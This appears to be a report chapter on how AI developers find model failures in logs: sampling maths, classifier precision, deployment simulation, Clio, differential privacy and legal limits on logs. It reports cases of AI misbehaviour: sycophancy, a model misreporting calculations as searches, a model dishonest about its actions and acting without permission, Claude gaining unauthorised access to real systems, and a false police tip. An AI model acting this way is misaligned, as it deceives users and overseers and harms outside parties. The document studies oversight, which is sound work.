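The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. In March, he and other company leaders had received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt, but GPT-4o remained the default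 until August, and ChatGPT remained sycophantic for some people through the summer. The milder form of the fault lasted months, compared with days for the glaring form, which favours the second reading.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another, later fault, this one mostly harmless, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin", and they found that its use had risen by 175%.

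That did not look alarming, and OpenAI traced the cause only after GPT-5.4, a few months later. A reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit had spread to replies without that personality. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which makes such mentions about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. When staff found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit. Counting a word in ChatGPT's traffic is easy, but someone first had to notice the mentions of goblins and think of counting them.

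### Whether the promised changes worked

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good post-mortem of an outage and thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. If testers feel that half of all updates are slightly off, a company that always follows their judgment will hold back many good ones. OpenAI's explanation has no figures on how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine.

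OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had said in its first statement that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

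OpenAI soon had a sycophancy evaluation. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paid users. A/B tests could now show the problem because OpenAI was measuring it. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the evaluations used a similar score, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. The A/B results are stronger evidence than the offline scores because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI called them preliminary.

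OpenAI soon used the new check when it made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. It announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer quoted the announcement and complained that "Great question!" now appeared in replies where it hadn't before. Both may be right if the tests don't count stock compliments as sycophancy.

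Usage metrics still mattered to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Some people were still attached to GPT-4o when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at perhaps 100,000 people. In October 2026, a year and a half after the episode, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

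OpenAI has also added a step before the A/B test, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and uses automated graders to look for bad behaviour. Users never see the candidate's replies, and the result does not depend on whether they would have liked them. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations, with account identifiers removed, from users who allow such use of their data.

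*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that staff registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before GPT-5.4 was released. Across all the releases studied, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. When GPT-5.4's rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. In a retrospective test, an automated search for unfamiliar problems also found that a model had used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search, which the company had missed before an earlier release.

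Simulation would probably have exposed HH's flattery if a grader had been checking for it. Like A/B tests, simulation can miss rare behaviour, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also replays conversations that people had with an older model, and people may talk to a new one differently. Since it simulates only a single reply, it could also miss a fault that builds up over many turns.

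In spring 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception had rarely delayed a release. The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a model due out in October. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, though it had become less prone to laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and stopping it from giving up when it runs into difficulty.

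## Reviewing conversation logs

A developer that stores conversations can look for failures in what the model wrote, whether or not anyone complained. The volume of messages makes this difficult. ChatGPT's users reportedly sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Developers can search logs on this scale in three ways. People can read a random sample. A classifier, a program (often another language model) that labels whether a log shows a given problem, can scan every conversation. Or a fast filter can pick out suspicious conversations for a slower, more careful review.

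### What a random sample can find

A random sample works well for common failures. If 20 out of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations contain an invented source, the true share is probably between 1% and 3%. Readers can also notice things nobody told them to look for, such as frequent mentions of goblins.

Rare failures are another matter. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case is:

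P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing a case. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 3 million conversations. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person.

Finding nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose staff read 10,000 randomly chosen messages and find no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a sample this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

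(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

If reviewers find no failures in a large random sample of messages, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 10,000 messages, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 780,000 failures a day at 2.6 billion messages a day. This assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 1.6 million a day.

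The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Reading logs also exposes private conversations to strangers, which is one reason some developers use tools such as Anthropic's Clio that show staff only summaries.

### The base-rate problem

A classifier can check every conversation, but if the failure is rare, the classifier has to be extremely accurate or most of the conversations it flags will be harmless. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the classifier flags 90% of real cases (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). In a million conversations, it would flag 9 of the 10 real cases and about 1,000 harmless conversations.

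Only 0.9% of the flags are real, so a person who checks them has to open about 112 conversations to find one failure. With recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence p, the general formula is:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The same classifier is much more precise when the failure is more common. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contain the failure, nearly half of the flags are correct. To match that precision when only 1 in 100,000 contain it, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a hundred times lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

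People who check mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. As a result, some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A classifier's test results can misrepresent how it will perform on live traffic. If half of the conversations in a test set contain the failure, the classifier above has a precision of 99.9%, compared with 0.9% in real use. Its recall should be similar in both settings if the test cases resemble the real ones, but recall on live traffic is hard to check. The classifier misses only one case per million conversations, so staff would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. In practice,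 developers estimate recall from cases that somebody has already recognised.

### A cheap filter before a careful review

Reviewing conversations in two stages saves money. Suppose a simple filter costs $0.0001 per conversation and a careful review by a large model costs $0.01. Reviewing a million conversations carefully would cost $10,000. If the filter runs first and flags 2% of them for careful review, the total is $100 + $200 = $300.

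A second review also removes false alarms. Suppose a second classifier checks the 1,009 flags from the earlier example and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 8 real cases and 10 false ones, few enough for a person to read. But the two stages together miss about 2 of the 10 real cases, and the second stage cannot recover cases the first one missed. These figures also hold only if the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated. If both flag the same harmless conversations, many more false alarms will remain.

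A filter can also make the sample that people read more likely to include rare failures. Suppose it flags 1% of all conversations, and these contain 90% of the failures that occur once in a million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 flagged conversations then has a 59% chance of including at least one such failure, compared with 1% for a sample of the same size from all conversations. Staff can still estimate the overall rate if they correct for the skewed sample and also read some unflagged conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes this kind of sampling for very rare failures. For tests on the model itself, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that uses a thirtieth of the usual number of sample runs to estimate how often a small model, Qwen 3 4B, shows rare harmful behaviour.

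OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that combines logistic classifiers, which are simple and need little compute, with reasoning models to choose the data most worth evaluating. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, assess whether something ChatGPT did had caused it, and group the results by theme.

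Nobody told the judges which failures to expect. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. The request was ambiguous and the user might have meant only certain cells, so a judge would have had trouble finding the mistake without the user's reaction. In another, each of ChatGPT's replies would have looked fine on its own, but over eight turns it kept ending them with the same offer to do the next step, until the user told it to stop.

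Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. That makes mood a weak filter for counting failures. If it worsens in 5% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations. Mood is more useful for discovering new kinds of failure, because a few examples of each are enough. Sheahan reports that users apparently could not perceive some of the problems that the judges found. But the method would still miss a user who is given the wrong appeal deadline, believes it and leaves happy.

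### Estimates of users in crisis

The best-known figures from OpenAI's logs are counts of users in distress, not of failures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentages of users who show signs of a mental-health crisis or of heavy emotional dependence on ChatGPT in a given week. Platformer applied the first percentage to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people, and the other totals below are calculated the same way.

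| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

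To produce the estimates, OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how the model should respond, and outside experts reviewed the guides. A system then flagged conversations in real traffic that showed the signs, which are not diagnoses. OpenAI called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change significantly and that later measurements might not be comparable.

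The announcement gives no error rates for the system, and even small ones could distort estimates this low. If a typical user sends 20 messages a week and one flagged message is enough to count that user, a false-positive rate of 0.002% per message would wrongly flag about 0.04% of users, more than half of the 0.07% in the first row. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

Human judgement is uncertain here too. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. That is about how often two raters would agree if each were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent.

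OpenAI also estimated that its latest update had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations involving severe mental-health symptoms or suicide, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. But it gave no absolute rates for real traffic, so it was unclear how many such replies remained. It also used the same guidelines to train and measure the model, so any gaps in them would affect both the training and the measurement.

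*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reported absolute rates in 2026. The table below shows how many of every 100,000 replies broke the rules in each category, along with the forecast for GPT-5.4.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

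These figures count bad replies, not people in distress, so they do not update the October percentages. A sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 25 bad mental-health replies at GPT-5.2's rate and 36 at GPT-5.4's, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise in bad replies involving emotional reliance, from about 88 to 225, is too large to be chance. But the new model may not be the only reason for that rise, because rates often varied as much while a single model was in use as they did between models, and OpenAI sometimes changed the system prompt during that time.

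Transluce, an outside research group, tested 77 versions of chatbots from several companies in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to less obvious ones, such as role-play about suicide. A classifier may well do poorly on the same cases.

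Recognising a crisis helps only if it leads to action. ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers did not alert their parents, according to a report covered by Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

### Looking for unfamiliar failures before release

OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which a candidate model responds to recent conversations before its release, is also a form of log review. Across the releases OpenAI studied, its automated search for unfamiliar problems found only one new kind of misconduct, and only in retrospect.

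Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model sometimes did a calculation and presented it as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Users had little reason to complain, since the result might well be right, but the behaviour is visible in the log of tool calls. It also appeared when OpenAI had GPT-5.1 respond to WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, so old conversations can reveal a new model's behaviour.

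For GPT-5.4, the team calculated how common a new kind of misconduct would have to be for a post-release audit of real traffic to find it. They assumed that the auditor would recognise any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team chose 0.5% to keep the overall risk of missing a kind at 5% even if there were ten new kinds.

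The audit found no new kind of failure. If the assumption holds, any that existed probably occurred less than once in 35,000 replies. At 2.6 billion replies a day, such a failure could still occur up to about 74,000 times a day. The evidence for the assumption is weak because it is mainly the one retrospective success with calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

The simulation excludes conversations from people who do not share their data for this purpose, as well as temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. A failure that arises mainly when the model reads an attached spreadsheet would probably not appear in it.

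After GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the real results, the team replaced its registered forecasts with ones from an improved method. The revised forecasts usually predicted large changes better than assuming no change did, but across all 20 categories they were no better. The biggest error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The team attributes this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system.

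Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools for 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. That model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of earlier tool calls, and it imitated the tools well enough that a model asked to pick the real session did little better than chance.

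### Anthropic's searches of 2026

Anthropic's searches in the summer of 2026 covered evaluations and internal use, not customer traffic. They showed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that had internet access because of a configuration mistake. This is a clear case of detection lag, because the logs existed all along. Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but in general had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

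A disclosure by another company prompted the first search, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models broke out of a test environment |
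| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs |
| July 24 | Staff have identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August | Staff find transcripts that the search missed, and the January incident among them |

The review took a day to find incidents dating back about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. A random sample of 10% of the runs would have had only a 47% chance of including at least one of the six.

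The first search relied on an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, staff found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. This set contained the January incident, which had happened about seven months earlier. Nobody had run a classifier on those transcripts, so a more accurate one would not have helped.

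Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence about its recall. A search that catches only 47% of incidents like these would have a 5% chance of catching all four. Staff also knew by then what these four looked like. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

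Another failure in internal use occurred on July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a police website's form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

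CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to October 7, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic may have known about the failure for some time before it contacted the police, so detection may have taken less than 81 days. The spam label kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also made people outside Anthropic less likely to notice the failure.

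### When the reviewer shares the model's blind spots

In many of these searches, a language model reviewed the output of a closely related model. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade replies from the GPT-5 series, and Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts. Such models learn from much of the same data, so they may share mistakes. If the first model wrongly gives 28 days as the deadline for a parking appeal, the reviewer may make the same error and approve the answer. If training on users' ratings has led both models to favor flattery, the reviewer may not flag it.

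A reviewer can also adopt the model's mistaken view of what is happening. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, one type would have missed the most serious incident because it was misled by the model's reasoning.

Reviewers have some advantages, because they can see how the conversation turned out, take more time and concentrate on one question. GPT-5 graders could recognise calculator hacking in a GPT-5 model because the record of tool calls contradicted what the model told the user. Sheahan also found that more capable judges did better. GPT-5 beat the older o3, which beat o1, largely because of better recall. But developers deploy their newest models as well as using them as reviewers, and a more capable model may make subtler mistakes.

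A forecast can appear accurate even when the graders miss a kind of failure entirely. In OpenAI's simulation, the same graders produced both the forecast and the measurement after release. If they cannot detect a certain kind of failure, they will count zero cases both times.

Using a second reviewer to estimate how many failures the first one missed does not account for failures that neither can recognise. If the first reviewer finds *a* failures, the second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is *ab*/*c*. Suppose there are 100 failures, 50 of which neither reviewer can recognise. Each finds 80% of the other 50, independently. They find 40 each and have 32 in common, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, half the true number.

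Using another company's model as the reviewer may make the estimate more accurate, although models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Giving the reviewer information from outside the conversation, such as the city's current parking rules, helps more. Developers can also plant known failures in the logs to see whether the reviewer flags them, but they can only plant kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

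## What privacy rules and missing records hide

Even a perfect reviewer can find failures only in logs that exist and that the reviewer is allowed to read. A log can be unavailable because the developer never stored it, has deleted it, or does not let its staff read it, or because another company holds it.

### Logs out of reach

Under a zero data retention agreement, a business customer's prompts and the model's replies pass through the developer's servers, but the developer doesn't store them. If the contract allows it, a program could still check the text while the model is processing it, but the developer can't review it later. If the customer complains a week later, the only copy of the conversation is the customer's own.

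Other logs exist for a limited time. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the company's periods for each product, which it may extend for legal reasons:

| Product | How long OpenAI keeps conversations | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Depends on the user's settings |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; the same for unsaved chats | Not by default |
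| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, and up to 30 days after deletion | Not by default |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; the customer controls any other storage | Not by default |
| API with zero data retention | Not at all | Nothing to train on |

Some failures take more than 30 days to detect. Claude Code's default effort stayed lowered for 34 days, so under a rule that deletes conversations after 30 days, none from before the change would have remained when Anthropic reversed it. A developer can keep counts after deleting the text, but only of things it chose to count before the deletion.

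Opting out of training does not delete a chat, but it can limit how staff use it. For example, OpenAI's deployment simulation leaves out users who have not agreed to share their data. Anthropic also restricts its engineers' access to conversations, and the consequences became clear in 2025.

A company that builds a product on another company's model usually decides what happens to its users' conversations. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the business customer is the "controller" of the personal data its users enter, and Anthropic only processes the data on the customer's behalf. The customer may hold complete logs that Anthropic cannot search.

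Developers of downloadable models receive no logs, because the software that runs the weights does not need to connect to the developer. The software could send reports back, but someone else often writes it, and users can block its connection.

### The Claude infrastructure bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its replies worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the details:

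| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | From September 4; everywhere by September 18 | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 | The model sometimes lost the most probable next word |

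At first the misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages probably went there too. Some people therefore got repeated bad replies while others had no trouble. Someone trying to reproduce the fault through Google's cloud service would have had little chance, because it affected fewer than one in 250,000 requests there.

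Anthropic partly blamed its privacy rules for the slow diagnosis. The company said its controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", particularly interactions that users have not submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers who read a complaint online often could not look at the conversation behind it.

Much of the delay had other causes. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because they had no system for matching online reports to recent changes.

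The word-selection fault was hard to reproduce even with the right prompt, because its appearance also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the underlying defect. Engineers removed the workaround on August 26 because they thought they had already fixed the cause.

Access to every conversation would have helped with only some of this. A program can count Thai characters in English replies without anyone reading them, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. A record of which server handled a request doesn't have to reveal what the user wrote. Unit tests, which check small parts of a program against known answers, need no user data either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an engineer, Mike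 Hearn, who was struck by their apparent absence.

Reading conversations would have helped most with vague complaints that Claude had got worse. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating such complaints without weakening privacy, and more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live system.

### How Clio summarises conversations

A developer can also learn from conversations that its staff do not read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

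1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names, places and other identifying details. A question about a fine in a particular town might become "asks about the deadline for appealing a parking fine".
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
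4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

Analysts see only the clusters that remain. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no clusters with private information.

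The tool is good at finding common patterns that nobody predicted. For example, it showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information.

Analysts are likely to miss rare failures. Suppose that in a million conversations, ten users get the wrong appeal deadline, and the software discards clusters with fewer than 25 users (an invented threshold). If those ten conversations form their own cluster, analysts never see it.

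More likely, the ten end up in a larger cluster, such as 5,000 conversations about parking fines. If the model that describes this cluster reads 50 of them at random, the chance that it sees at least one of the ten is:

1 − (1 − 10/5,000)^50 ≈ 10%

Even then, one wrong deadline among 50 conversations would probably not change the description.

Analysing more conversations can get a failure past the threshold. If a failure affects ten users per million conversations, a sample of about 3.4 million has a 95% chance of including at least 25 affected users. At Clio's 2024 price of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, analysing that many would cost about $1,660. But Clio would still have to group those users' conversations into a separate cluster, and a failure that only ten people ever experience would remain hidden. Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio unsuitable for finding rare behaviour, however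 serious.

A summary can also omit the failure at the first step. For example, "Asks about the deadline for appealing a parking fine" fits the conversation whether the answer was right or wrong. Analysts can instead have the model answer another question, such as whether the reply contained an error, but a model that has learned the wrong deadline will not detect that error.

Such questions can also produce false alarms. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if it has to name one, and may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The accuracy figures from 2024 cover the topics of conversations, not judgements about how the model behaved.

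Anthropic relaxes some of the protections when it looks for misuse. It keeps the small clusters, skips the final check and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. Anthropic could look for its model's mistakes in the same way, but more staff would then have access to more private information.

### The price of a mathematical guarantee

Clio's layers reduce the risk to privacy without proving a limit on it, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that safeguards of this kind can leak private details. Differential privacy offers a provable limit. It requires that adding or removing any one conversation should make little difference to the probability of any result:

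Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the analysis, x and x′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If δ is negligible, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and about 55 when ε is 4.

To meet this condition, the analysis adds random noise. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that adds noise when it forms clusters, counts their members and chooses keywords to describe them. The model that writes the final descriptions receives only the keywords. The paper compares the results with those of a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations.

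Without any noise, URANIA's summaries covered 90.7% of the topics that the simplified Clio had found. They covered 72.3% at the loosest privacy setting and 7.8% at the strictest. Between those settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting, with a total ε of at least 4, was not very strict.

The loss was also uneven. Moving from the loosest setting to a slightly stricter one cut the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappear altogether. When a language model compared individual summaries, it still chose URANIA's in 62% to 70% of cases. A developer who judged the system by how well its summaries read would therefore not notice how much was missing.

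URANIA's guarantee protects one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone who has had many. Protecting a person with up to 50 conversations in one cluster requires about 50 times as much noise in the count. At an ε of 1, the noise's standard deviation would rise from about 1.4 to about 70, enough to hide ten people with the wrong appeal deadline.

### The case for the limits

People tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read, such as thoughts of suicide. In a study described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford group found that over half of Claude conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

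Hackers could steal a developer's stored logs, and a court can order the developer to hand them over, as courts have in copyright and injury lawsuits. Users can also feel that the developer breaches their trust by reviewing their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent.

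Users who expect someone to read their chats may leave out a symptom or not ask at all. They would then get worse help, and the developer would get a less useful log. But these users also have a lot to lose from undetected failures. Someone who asks about a frightening symptom has as much reason to want the developer to find out about a dangerous answer as to want the chat deleted.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

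The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in their models. The newspaper and other publishers that later joined the case wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they needed its logs to find out. Users would rarely report this failure, because someone who gets the text of a paid article has little reason to complain.

On May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and API outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention.

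For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that users believed they had deleted. These records did not help OpenAI find failures, because it stored them separately and let a small legal and security team use them only to meet legal obligations.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

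The publishers also wanted to examine older conversations. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The two sides then fought over 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out business and API customers.

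OpenAI proposed to search the sample of 20 million chat logs and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. In January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the company's privacy objection and upheld an order to produce the whole sample. The whole sample is much more useful for measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles, because a search can miss relevant conversations. Producing it also exposes the conversations of many more people who have nothing to do with the case, although OpenAI first removed or masked identifying details.

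In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions in News Plaintiffs' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026). They want the jury to be told that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs.

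They also allege that OpenAI could search its data all along. According to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), they say an OpenAI engineer's testimony revealed that the company had collected about 78 million de-identified conversations before the lawsuit and, soon after, had built a filter that detected and counted copied passages. They complain that the 20 million conversations they received were too heavily redacted to use.

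O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy. If the publishers are right, OpenAI could measure a failure that it told outsiders was impractical to look for. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether to decide the copyright claims without a full trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

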